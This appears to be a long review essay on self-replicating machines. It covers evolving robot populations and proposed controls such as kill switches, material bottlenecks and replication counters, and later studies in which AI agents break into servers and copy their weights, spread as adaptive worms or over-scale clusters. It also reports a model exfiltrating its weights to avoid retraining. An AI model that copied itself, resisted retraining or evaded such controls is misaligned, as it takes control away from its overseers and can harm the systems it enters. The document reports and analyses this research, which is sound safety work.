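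Von Neumann's machine would have built copies of itself from about a dozen kinds of elementary part. The Cornell robot needs only one kind, but that part is a finished machine that already contains the complete replication program. The parent never copies a description of itself, so its descendants cannot evolve. Whoever stocks the feeding stations also controls the population.

Lipson did not think this disqualified the robots, because he regarded self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings. He pointed out that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space.

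In 2021 *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, by Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard, described "xenobots", swimming clusters of frog cells that can reproduce. When the researchers put loose frog cells in the dish, the clusters swept them into piles, and the larger piles developed into new clusters that could do the same. Using a computer search to find better parent shapes prolonged the process, but it still died out after a few generations, and people had to supply fresh cells. In 2022 *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described robots that assemble small lattice blocks into structures, more robots or larger robots. The blocks carry power and data, and people have to make them.

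The most recent work of this kind, *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025), is about robots that grow. The team built bars called Truss Links, which stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and have a magnetic connector at each end. Six links crawled together, joined into a flat shape and folded themselves into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66% faster down a slope.

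In another test, a seven-link robot reached down through a slot, lifted a flat arrangement of six links and held it while the links closed into a new tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts after the team settled on a layout. If the new tetrahedron had then picked up a seventh link, as the older robot did, the older robot would have helped to make a copy of itself.

Each link contains more than $200 of materials, and a person at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical test. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands instead of an operator, the links reached the last flat shape in 44.3% of runs but never formed a tetrahedron.

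Truss Link robots can take parts from other robots as well as from the floor. Wyder and colleagues think robots will need to do this because human engineers are unlikely to keep up with maintaining so many machines. Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism* quotes a similar argument and an admission that the idea "conjures some bad sci-fi scenarios". A rule about whose parts a robot may take would be a distinct constraint because it would matter only for machines that change their own bodies, including those that grow without reproducing.

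### Robots that breed

None of these modular robots passes on a description of itself that can vary, which evolution requires. Robots in the Robot Baby project in Amsterdam did so in 2016. *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, de Carlo and colleagues, 2017) describes the two parents, Spider and Gecko, which could not walk at first. Each tried different gaits while an overhead camera measured its progress. A robot counted as an adult once it could walk to a red light in a corner of the arena.

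At the light, the two robots exchanged messages over a wireless network and sent their genotypes, the digital descriptions of their bodies, to a server. The server swapped random sections of the genotypes and added mutations to produce a genotype for a child. The team then printed the parts and assembled the child by hand. Building a robot took about a day, and parts in different colours made it easy to see which features came from which parent.

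The project completed one reproductive cycle, so no population evolved. Selection was trivial because each robot accepted the only mate available. The hardware was fragile, and an average of one and a half motors broke per run in the walking tests.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which several British universities ran with partners in Amsterdam, automated more of the building. Eiben and colleagues explain that in this kind of system, robot arms collect body parts from 3D printers, take processors, batteries, sensors and motors from a store, and assemble them as the genotype specifies. In Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021), Alan Winfield, one of the project's leaders, compared the work to farming and said the team was interested in "breeding robots" in the literal sense. *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop*, an editorial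 by Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues (2024), still presented design and production without human intervention as a possibility offered by new technology.

People keep one kind of control even in a fully automated system. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* points out that engineers choose the hardware first, and that this choice determines which bodies evolution can explore. If the store of parts contains no motor strong enough to break a bone, no descendant will have one, though evolution may still combine weaker parts into something dangerous.

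*Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) shows how much the designs have improved. Its robots evolved to pick up, turn and flip objects, to hold a hammer and to hang from a bar. But much as in 2000, the evolution took place in simulation, and the team then built the winning designs by screwing ready-made motors into printed parts.

### The distance from raw materials

The 1980 NASA team called a factory's ability to make all its own parts "closure." By this measure, every robot described so far is far from reproducing, because it starts from finished modules, bought motors and processors or, in the xenobots' case, living cells.

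Alex Ellery, a space-robotics engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has worked for years on self-replicating machines, which he wants to use to industrialise the Moon. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) begins with the RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts. It cannot make its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors, and it cannot assemble itself or find its own materials. Computer chips are the worst obstacle, since a plant that makes them costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes. Ellery would avoid chips altogether and build simple circuits from vacuum tubes. By 2022 his group had printed electric motors, but no working computing components.

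He concluded that physical self-replicating machines were within reach. Printing a motor is progress towards one, but a lunar machine would also have to mine, refine and assemble everything else. Until machines can do this, all such robots have a vitamin architecture by default, because they need parts that only people can supply.

### Whether breeding in a supervised centre is self-reproduction

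Jelisavcic and colleagues thought future robots might reproduce with no people involved. They recommended that engineers avoid robotic equivalents of eggs and pregnancy, and build all new robots in a single production centre with a "kill switch".

Robots under this arrangement probably do not reproduce themselves, in the sense of making copies that can make further copies. Spider and Gecko carried descriptions but had no constructor, and a production centre makes robots but not other production centres. Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* calls such a system an "evofactory" and contrasts it with "smart matter" that would replicate without any infrastructure. The Symbrion robotics project pursued that aim with only limited success. However, biologists say that viruses reproduce, even though a virus also has no machinery for copying itself.

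Whichever word is right, the population can grow only as fast as the centre can build robots, however many pairs send in their genotypes. Closing the centre stops the growth.

But a population of robots can evolve even if the robots don't reproduce themselves, because evolution needs only inherited differences and selection, and a supervised centre can supply both. The centre keeps the number of robots under control, but the thousandth robot may still differ greatly from anything its makers approved.

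### Second-order engineering

In 2021 Eiben, who had worked on both breeding projects, joined an ecologist and two philosophers to argue that evolving robots need ethical guidelines of their own. Their central idea is second-order engineering, in which people design an evolutionary system, which then designs the robots. They concluded that ethical concerns about the robots should become design principles for the people who build the system.

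They give two reasons to expect surprises. Evolution produces many failures for each success, and the more arbitrary bodies a system creates, the more likely it is that one will be harmful. Large evolutionary changes also often come from existing features taking on new functions, so their direction and size are hard to predict.

Eiben and colleagues think robots with only the intelligence of animals could do serious harm because they have bodies. This danger would not depend on superintelligent machines, which many people doubt will arrive. Ants and wasps achieve a great deal through numbers and cooperation.

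They distinguish three risks:

- **Multiplication.** Robots could reproduce so fast that they used up space, energy or materials.
- **Maladaptation.** Selection rewards whatever helps with the assigned task, whatever else it does. Robots bred to gather building materials might take houses apart for the stone or cut up car tyres for the rubber, and might injure people who got in the way.
- **Domination.** Robots could come to surpass people intellectually, physically or in emotional stability, and begin to arrange people's lives for them. They might be as kind as a good parent, but people would lose some of their autonomy.

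The argument for separate rules is strongest for maladaptation. A designer who has seen a robot steal tyres might well forbid it, but second-order engineering can produce robots that nobody has seen before. Multiplication is also a distinct risk, though it would require robots that find and process their own materials, which none yet does. A machine designed in the ordinary way could also dominate people by running their lives, so a rule against domination would apply to many machines that neither reproduce nor evolve.

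Eiben and colleagues predicted that the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously would probably appear within a decade. Half that time has passed, and the robots of September 2026 still evolved in simulation. But they argue that waiting would be risky, because work that begins only when problems arise will probably come too late.

### Three controls and how evolution could defeat them

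The first control they propose is central reproduction. A centre can count the robots, limit how many it makes in a day, test each one before release and halt evolution by shutting down. The second is prediction, which means simulating where the population is heading and intervening early. The third is value loading, a term they take from Bostrom for giving the robots goals that make them safe. For instance, engineers might build robots with no desire to reproduce outside the centre.

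Each control has a weakness that evolving robots might exploit but ordinary robots would not, because evolving robots can pass on whatever helped them escape to their descendants. Robots might find a way to reproduce outside the centre. Eiben and colleagues call this the "Jurassic Park scenario" and consider it very unlikely, but would guard against it by controlling the supply of an essential ingredient.

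Prediction could fail because the robots stopped sharing their data. Eiben and colleagues think this is more realistic, and propose that every robot carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. They admit that even with full data, nobody can yet predict how robots will evolve in the real world, but argue that weather forecasts and epidemic models are useful without being exact. Robots also have an advantage over wild animals as subjects because, according to *Real-World Robot Evolution*, people can program and observe their bodies, brains and behaviour more fully.

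Value loading is the least secure of the three, because the values may change from one generation to the next, as the robots' other traits do. Engineers would have to check every new robot's values before it left the centre. The technology to combine fixed values with adaptable bodies and behaviour does not yet exist, and Eiben and colleagues call for it to be developed.

Evolution might also favour robots that appeal to their keepers. Keepers could give robots with big eyes or lovable sounds extra energy, let them breed or leave the kill switch alone. The British Principles of Robotics forbid makers to exploit vulnerable users with an illusion of feelings, but here no maker would have intended the illusion. A rule suited to breeding would stop the people who choose which robots reproduce from seeing or hearing them, so that charm could not affect the choice.

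How quickly charm would spread depends on how many extra offspring it brings. Suppose one robot in 100 has an appealing feature that gives it 10% more offspring than the others. If chance plays no part, robots with the feature will be a majority after 49 generations. With 100 robots in each generation and a centre that makes one a day, that would take over 13 years. A centre that made 1,000 a day would get there in five days, assuming that the robots could develop and be evaluated that fast. Safeguards therefore have to keep pace with production, and inspectors who can keep up with today's laboratories might be too slow for an automated factory.

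### Who answers for an evolved robot

A responsibility gap occurs when someone should take responsibility for a serious risk of harm, but there is no obvious person to hold responsible. Eiben and colleagues stress that somebody must be responsible for monitoring the process and taking precautions, as well as for any accident that follows.

Evolution leaves a gap in responsibility because engineers write the genetic code and the rules for mutation and mixing but do not choose the results. If a twentieth-generation robot cuts up a tyre, its keeper may never have seen that behaviour before, and the engineers can say they never designed it.

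Eiben and colleagues fill the gap by adapting a theory by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that people can have meaningful control over a system without steering it directly. Such control has two conditions. The first, "tracking", is that the system must behave in line with human values and interests. The second, "tracing", is that its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally. Eiben's group adds that people should be able to monitor the process as it happens.

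They believe that a production centre and good predictions would do much to meet the tracking condition, since people could see the robots drifting away from human interests and stop production. They concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Record-keeping helps with part of this condition. A centre can log the whole family tree, inspect each new genotype before building the robot, and delete any that fails a safety test.

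But a log can't replace understanding. It might show that the tyre-cutting robot inherited its claw from one parent and its attraction to rubber from the other, even though nobody could have foreseen what the combination would do. If the theory requires a person who understands the process, even a complete log doesn't close the gap.

In many countries the keeper of a dangerous wild animal is liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful and could not have predicted the attack. A legislature could make the operator of a breeding centre liable in the same way for all the robots bred there and their descendants. This would settle who pays and give the operator a reason to be cautious. It would not provide the missing understanding, and it would help little if the harm were too large for any operator to pay for. But it weakens the claim that evolution leaves nobody to hold responsible,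 since lawmakers can name somebody in advance.

### Layers of defence on the Moon

Eiben had earlier worked with Ellery on how to keep self-replicating lunar machines under control. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, borrow the idea of layered defence from the Royal Navy, whose ships rely on several successive systems to stop an air attack. They list six things that people could deny the machines:

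1. the ability to reproduce outside central factories;
2. sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon and would have to come from Earth as salt;
3. tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from central mines near the lunar south pole;
4. the ability to learn while they work;
5. the ability to send messages to one another, though they could still receive them;
6. the ability to evolve.

Cutting off the supply of salt from Earth would stop the machines from replicating everywhere. Without salt, they could not make certain magnets, glass, silicone or the materials they need to refine metal, and without magnets they would have no motors. Cutting off the supply of metals on the Moon itself would be a second way to stop replication. The supply points would become bottlenecks as the population of machines grew, and cutting off salt would not work on Mars.

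Central factories are the most drastic layer, and Ellery and Eiben reject them as impractical because a fixed number of factories would end the exponential growth that makes replicators attractive. Central factories would therefore be unsuitable for someone who wants a million lunar machines, but they would do little to hinder researchers who want to study evolution.

The ban on learning may make the machines easier to predict, but it may also make them worse at their jobs. Their simple analogue circuits would vary slightly from copy to copy, and some adjustment would help each one work properly.

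To prevent evolution, the machines would store their genetic instructions with error correction. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each instruction and follow the majority. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the number Ellery and Eiben suggest, at least three would have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about one in 100,000 trillion. Better codes give similar protection with less memory. None of these methods would help if a single fault damaged all the copies together, or if the circuit that compared them failed.

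Ellery and Eiben consider letting machines learn and evolve within limits, for instance by rewarding only approved kinds of change, but they are sceptical. They argue that partial control may be worse than none because it offers "an illusion of control". This is too strong as a general rule, since a recall that removes most of the dangerous machines still gains time, but it is a fair warning about safeguards that nobody has tested against an evolving population.

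### A counter that runs out

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) added a cap on replication cycles, like the NASA team's limit on generations. Ellery modelled it on human cells, which lose a little of the protective DNA at the ends of their chromosomes each time they divide. After about 50 divisions, the ends are too short and the cell stops dividing.

Ellery's machine stores its instructions in small magnetic rings, with a tail of blank rings attached. Before each round of replication, it removes one ring from its tail, and it gives its offspring equally short tails. Replication stops when the tail is gone. If each machine makes two offspring per round, the population triples each time, and a tail of 13 rings limits the descendants of one machine to about 1.6 million.

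Freitas and Merkle thought a real replicator would probably wear out after a finite number of copies. But wear, like a fixed lifespan, would not limit the number of generations, whereas Ellery's tail does.

The cap is only as good as the copying. Suppose that a population doubles each round, and that each new copy has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its counter:

| Doublings | New copies made | Expected losses of the counter | Chance of at least one loss |
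|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.05 | 65% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1,074 | Practically certain |

A cap of ten doublings would almost certainly hold, but with a cap of 30, some machines would almost certainly lose their counters, in about a thousand separate failures. Any copies those machines made would also lack a counter, so by the thirtieth doubling about 16,000 machines would have none, on average. These would keep reproducing after the others stopped, and 16 doublings later there would be another billion machines, all without counters.

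A low cap is therefore safer because it allows fewer machines and gives the counter fewer chances to fail. Error correction would help with a high cap. If each machine kept three separate counters, followed the majority and restored any missing counter whenever it copied itself, the expected number of losses in 30 doublings would fall from 1,074 to about 0.003.

Ellery's counter is harder to lose than a number in a computer file, because a machine would have to build extra rings to lengthen its tail. But he notes that a machine that makes two offspring per round needs a second counter to stop it at two. If that counter jams, the machine can keep producing offspring without shortening its tail again, which he compares to cancer. A design that allows only one offspring per round doesn't need the second counter, but takes 20 or 21 rounds instead of 13 to reach a similar population.

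As a last resort, he would store a computer virus in every machine. If a machine began to make a third offspring, the virus would rewrite its neural networks so they could no longer do anything useful. He likens this to giving the machine brain cancer.

Ellery doubts that a runaway population is realistic. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he says that machines could spread only as far as their resources allowed, and that he is partly trying to show a worried public that engineers are working on the problem. The cap is still useful, because on a planet or moon rich in raw materials, resources might run out much later than people would like.

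### Whether reproduction makes a machine a form of life

All these controls are meant to prevent harm from the robots. Eiben and colleagues also ask whether people might owe evolving robots some protection, and give two reasons people might come to think they do. In biology, reproduction separates life from non-life, and these robots would reproduce, as well as move and consume energy. They would also be products of evolution and not only of human design. People might then feel obligations to them like those they feel to whales, dogs and cats, and might wonder whether using the kill switch meant turning off a machine or killing a living being.

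This is mainly a prediction about what people would feel, and it is in tension with the warning that robots could evolve to exploit human affection. A keeper who cannot bring herself to press the switch may be recognising a real duty or just responding to the robot's big eyes, and she can't tell which from her feelings alone.

The ability to reproduce does not seem to determine whether a machine is owed anything either. Few people think it wrongs bacteria to kill them, though bacteria reproduce. Cruelty to mules is wrong even though they are usually sterile. The xenobots of 2021 consisted of living cells and made others like themselves, but they had no nerve cells, so there is little reason to think they could suffer.

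Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. If they are right, a robot that evolved deserves the same treatment as an identical one designed by an engineer.

Defining life is also difficult. Ellery and Eiben start from a common definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, and ask what happens when engineers suppress a machine's copying errors. The machine might no longer be alive, might count as alive because it could still evolve if the suppression ended, or might be evolving very slowly. If moral claims depended on being alive in this sense, engineers could remove them by installing better error correction, without changing anything about the machine's experience. The capacity to suffer is a more plausible basis for moral claims,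 and it has no necessary connection with reproduction.

Perhaps the moral claim belongs to the robot species rather than to its members. Closing a production centre would end the line, though Ellery and Eiben note that existing robots could carry on working. People mourn extinct animals partly because nobody can bring them back, whereas a centre that kept its files could rebuild an extinct line of robots years later. A duty to the species might therefore require only keeping those files.

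### Bryson's case against machines with claims

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), Joanna Bryson argues that people have a duty not to build machines to which they would have obligations. In her view, societies shape both their machines and their moral rules, so they can choose whether artificial systems have moral claims rather than having to discover it. She thinks machines with such claims are possible but undesirable, and unlikely to fit into any coherent system of ethics.

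This rule is workable for a machine that someone designs. The designer can leave out features that might give the machine interests of its own, and can keep backups so that no individual machine is irreplaceable.

Second-order engineering makes Bryson's rule harder to follow. If robots that protect damaged limbs leave more offspring, evolution might give later generations something that works like pain. If it also felt like pain, the engineers would have built a machine with moral claims without choosing to. To follow the rule, they would have to test whether each generation can suffer, which nobody knows how to do reliably, or avoid evolving the kinds of control system that might make suffering possible. Either safeguard would be a constraint specific to machines that reproduce, because an ordinary machine cannot acquire feelings through breeding.

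Evolution would also be an especially bad way to create beings that can suffer, because it depends on many failures. In the Robot Baby team's design, a newborn that does not learn the required skills is recycled. This wastes plastic and motors when the robots are unfeeling, but if they could suffer, a breeding programme might need hundreds of miserable lives to produce one success.

Bryson's rule also has a gap. It covers which robots people should not make, but is little help once somebody has made one. If that robot could suffer, it would suffer just as much even though its maker was wrong to build it.

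### Votes and shares for minds that copy themselves

If people created minds with full moral status, copying them would raise a problem beyond suffering. Bostrom and Yudkowsky showed that a society could not both let such minds copy themselves freely and support every copy that ran out of money. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), extend this concern to political power and other goods that societies distribute per person.

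If a town of 1,000 people admits one digital mind and gives every resident a vote, and the mind's numbers then double ten times, the town has 1,024 digital voters, who outnumber the people and may agree on nearly everything. If the town also shares out $1,001,000 a year equally, each resident gets $1,000 before the doublings and about $495 after them, when the copies together collect just over half of the total.

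The town could limit copying, or it could change how it shares things out. It might have all the copies of one mind share a single vote, which would remove any political reward for copying. But copies that live different lives will come to want different things, and a copy that had lived independently for 30 years could fairly object to having a thousandth of a vote because of how it was born. The principle that origin makes no difference to moral status would support that objection.

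Alternatively, the town could require any mind that makes a copy to provide for it first. Parents already have a similar duty, and the rule would stop copying from draining public funds. It would not protect elections, because a rich mind could pay for as many new voters as it liked. Making copies wait to vote, as children do, would only postpone the takeover unless the town also limited the number of copies.

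So a limit on copying seems hard to avoid if votes are to remain equal. Such a limit is not quite comparable to forced sterilisation, though it can sound similar. Limits on human reproduction have often involved violence to people's bodies, whereas refusing to let a program copy itself onto computers that other people may own does not injure it. People who value having children also usually want to raise a new person rather than an exact copy of themselves, although a digital mind might care about copies just as much.

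When and how makers impose the limit also matters. If they build a mind that has no wish to copy itself, the limit frustrates nobody, though critics could object to making minds whose desires suit their makers. If the mind already wants copies, they owe it a justification, such as protecting the equal votes of everyone else. Ellery's shrinking tail might be justified this way, because it does no harm to the machine that carries it. His virus would not be, because it would destroy a parent's mind for starting a third child.

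## Programs and AI systems that copy themselves, 1988 to 2026

Robots still cannot reproduce without prepared parts, but computer programs have copied themselves for decades, because they can use computers that are already built. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers over a network. It spread much faster than he intended.

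### The Morris worm

Morris wanted the worm to spread without attracting attention, so he tried to stop it from installing many copies of itself on the same machine. According to the 1991 appeal ruling in *United States v. Morris*, the worm checked whether each computer it reached already had a copy, and normally did not install another if the computer reported that it did. Administrators could have protected their machines by making them report a copy falsely, so Morris programmed the worm to install itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

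Morris underestimated how often his worm would reach the same computer. If 70 copies arrived at an infected machine in a day, about ten would stay, and each would use processing time and send out more. Restarting a computer erased the worm, but people typically restarted them only every week or two. The worm deleted no files, but the accumulated copies slowed many machines until they were useless. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the Internet at the time, though this is little more than a guess. A friend of Morris's sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

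Morris's worm had no intelligence and did harm simply by multiplying. Morris had given it a constraint of its own, a limit on the number of copies per machine, but the limit failed because he set one number badly.

In 1990 a jury convicted Robert Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a general computer crime law from 1986. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage. The court held that it only had to prove he meant to enter computers without authorization, so the worm's unexpected speed was no defence.

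The case supports the view that existing law can deal with replicators, since prosecutors needed no special rule about self-copying and easily identified a responsible person. But the ruling relied on someone having intended the break-in, so it would be harder to apply to a developer whose AI system entered a computer without being told to.

### What an AI system has to copy

An AI agent built on a language model consists of files. The largest hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The rest contain the software that runs the model and a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that gives the model its task, carries out its commands and reports the results. In von Neumann's terms, the files are the description and the computer is a ready-made constructor.

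Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, divide the process of copying such a system into four steps:

1. Gain access to another computer.
2. Transfer the weights and the harness.
3. Install the supporting software and start the model.
4. Start the agent, so that it can accept tasks of its own.

They count a copy only if it runs separately, works like the original and would keep running if the original stopped, so a file that nobody has started does not count.

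The weights of one model with 122 billion parameters take up about 119 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about 16 minutes. Finding a computer that can run the model is harder, because models of this size need specialised processors (GPUs) with a great deal of memory. An AI system that copies itself therefore has a vitamin architecture, meaning that it relies on people to supply a part it cannot make, in this case the computer.

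Many of the most capable models are also closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model over the Internet. An agent that uses such a model can copy its harness but not the model. If the developer stopped the service, the agent and all its copies would stop too, as they would in a broadcast architecture. This protection lasts only as long as nobody, including the model, copies the weights out of the developer's systems. Open-weight models lack it because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

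Copying the weights may not copy the agent in every sense. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an agent with a coherent set of goals may also depend on its memory, its current context or a group of subordinate agents. Its goals might refer only to itself, like those of Salib's metal-bending AI, so it would gain nothing from a copy's success. There is some evidence that models treat their own shutdown differently from a machine's. OpenAI's o3 resisted less when researchers told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Copies that did not care about one another would still take up computers, but they would be less likely to help one another avoid removal.

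### Capability, propensity and access

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability (whether a system can copy itself if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025) adds a third factor, the environment, meaning the computers, permissions and security that the system encounters.

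Ordering a system to copy itself tests its capability to do so, and the result depends heavily on how much of the environment the testers have prepared. To measure its propensity to copy itself, testers have to see what it does without the order. A refusal is evidence about propensity, so it should count in an estimate of the overall risk but not in a measure of capability.

### Tests of separate skills

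The earliest tests broke replication into smaller tasks. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues, at the evaluation group now called METR, gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new conditions. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI later ran similar tests, in which the agent had to install a small, publicly available model instead of its own weights. Both companies concluded that the risk was low.

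RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. Some tasks require the agent to buy computing from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that financial services use. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded on them more than 60% of the time. The Institute still thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions.

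A system can score well on separate skills and still fail at the whole task. If replication takes four stages and a system has an independent 60% chance of completing each, it will complete all four only about 13% of the time. Some of the scores also overstate how reliably a system succeeds. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but this was its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 7% success rate per attempt would be enough to score above 50%.

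The tasks in Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues' *SOCK* (2025) are simpler. An agent must copy its own code, start a new process, keep a process running in the background, schedule a restart and copy its code to a neighbouring virtual machine. Eight models tried these five tasks and together passed 26 of 40. The tasks don't require moving model weights or acquiring computers or money. The benchmark's overall score is also hard to interpret because it rewards speed, stealth and low resource use. Two models tied for first place, though one passed all five tasks and the other only two.

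### Systems told to copy themselves

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first AI systems to make complete copies of themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The team used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, and told each system to create a running copy of itself on the same machine. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten, and neither ever refused.

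Some of the failures suggest a limited understanding of the task. In one, a system responded to a suspected conflict between programs by shutting down the process running its own model. In others, the Llama system did not take into account that a copy needed a working model, and once it started a dummy program and treated that as the copy's "brain".

The team's March 2025 study covered 32 models and required the copy to run in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like another computer. The testers again told the models to replicate and gave them the credentials to obtain the container. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded seven times. One of the successful models had only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer. More capable models generally did better.

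These tests showed that a system can install itself on a suitable computer it has permission to use. They left out the most obvious obstacle, which is that the computer's owner would usually not give permission.

### Breaking in as well as copying

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade removed that help in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a computer before installing a copy on it. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents to do both and named the target, but did not tell them what weakness to look for or how to install the copy. The team ran more than 1,000 trials in total. The table gives the results for some of the models on the first target.

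| Model | Trials | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, all trials | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The weights of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are not public, so these models installed Qwen's weights instead. Their results show that they could set up a replicator and might be able to copy themselves if they had their own weights and enough hardware. Progress was fast, with Claude Opus 4 released in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later, in February 2026.

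The refusals were not a reliable safeguard. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time at the first target, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third. Developers can train a model to refuse more consistently, but anyone with an open model's weights can remove that training.

The team also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then to Finland, then to India. Each copy received the original prompt and launched the next step. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers stopped it after three copies, although the last was working and could have continued.

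The targets were easy, however. Each had one deliberate weakness, exposed its login details more readily than most real systems do, and had no active defences. All had the hardware to run the model, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next target at a known address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable and vulnerable GPU servers.

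A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that could work out how to reach each new target without being told. The researchers built it around an open-weight model that can run on a single GPU, and tested it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. After seven days it had copied itself to an average of 20 machines, and the longest line of descent was seven generations. Only some of the copies included the language model.

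The Morris worm could exploit only the few weaknesses its author had chosen, so administrators could stop it by fixing those. The new worm devised its attacks as it spread, and it exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training data ended. People had still built it to spread, so the experiment provides no evidence that a model would choose to spread.

### Systems that nobody told to copy themselves

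In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how readily AI agents copy themselves. They tested 21 models, counting some twice because they ran them both with and without explicit reasoning. Each agent ran a service on a cluster, a group of computers whose management software can add or remove instances of a service. The agent's instructions did not mention copying, but it had permission to add instances of its own service.

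In one test, an agent had to keep a service responsive as requests piled up. Claude Sonnet 4 added 20 instances over ten trials and never exceeded what the task required. Qwen2.5-72B added 66 and exceeded the requirement every time.

In the other test, an automated process kept removing instances, and the agent had to keep the service available. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Of the 21 models, 11 created too many instances at least once in ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been very restrained in the first test, did so in nine of the ten. The two publications come from the same laboratory and use the same data, so they are not independent evidence.

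These results are weak evidence that AI systems want to multiply. Adding instances is the normal way to handle heavy traffic, and an agent that adds too many may simply be doing the task badly. The closed models also did not copy their weights, because they ran elsewhere and controlled the cluster remotely. But the results do show that an ordinary instruction to keep a service running can lead to uncontrolled copying, which is enough to justify a cap on the number of copies.

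Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents to use the cluster's resources. With the ban, OpenAI's o4-mini added instances in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they also warned that failure would lead to shutdown, it did so in three. They saw this increase as a sign of survival pressure, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance. They also describe the Claude models as obeying the ban perfectly, though in their own figures Claude Sonnet 4 added instances in all ten trials.

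In a test Pan and colleagues ran in March 2025, a system using Qwen2.5-72B read a notice that a new version would replace it, then copied itself to another server. But its instructions were to maintain "persistent operation" during the upgrade, which is close to an instruction to copy itself, and the team reports only one such trial.

Air and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus. Researchers trained the model on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This suggests that a model can try to copy itself to protect its existing goals, as Omohundro's argument predicts, but the researchers had given it a reason to.

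No model behaved harmfully or spontaneously in the AI Security Institute's tests, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. As of early December 2026, no AI system has been publicly confirmed to have copied itself without authorization outside a test. In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI agents acted together to hack another company. ABC News reported the incident in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), and METR investigated it in August. The incident is evidence about how agents behave in large numbers, not about self-copying.

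### Whether the copies would multiply

Whether a population of self-copying programs grows depends on how many working copies each program makes before somebody removes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and a program makes *n* attempts in its lifetime, it makes *s* × *n* copies on average. The population tends to grow if this number is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1.

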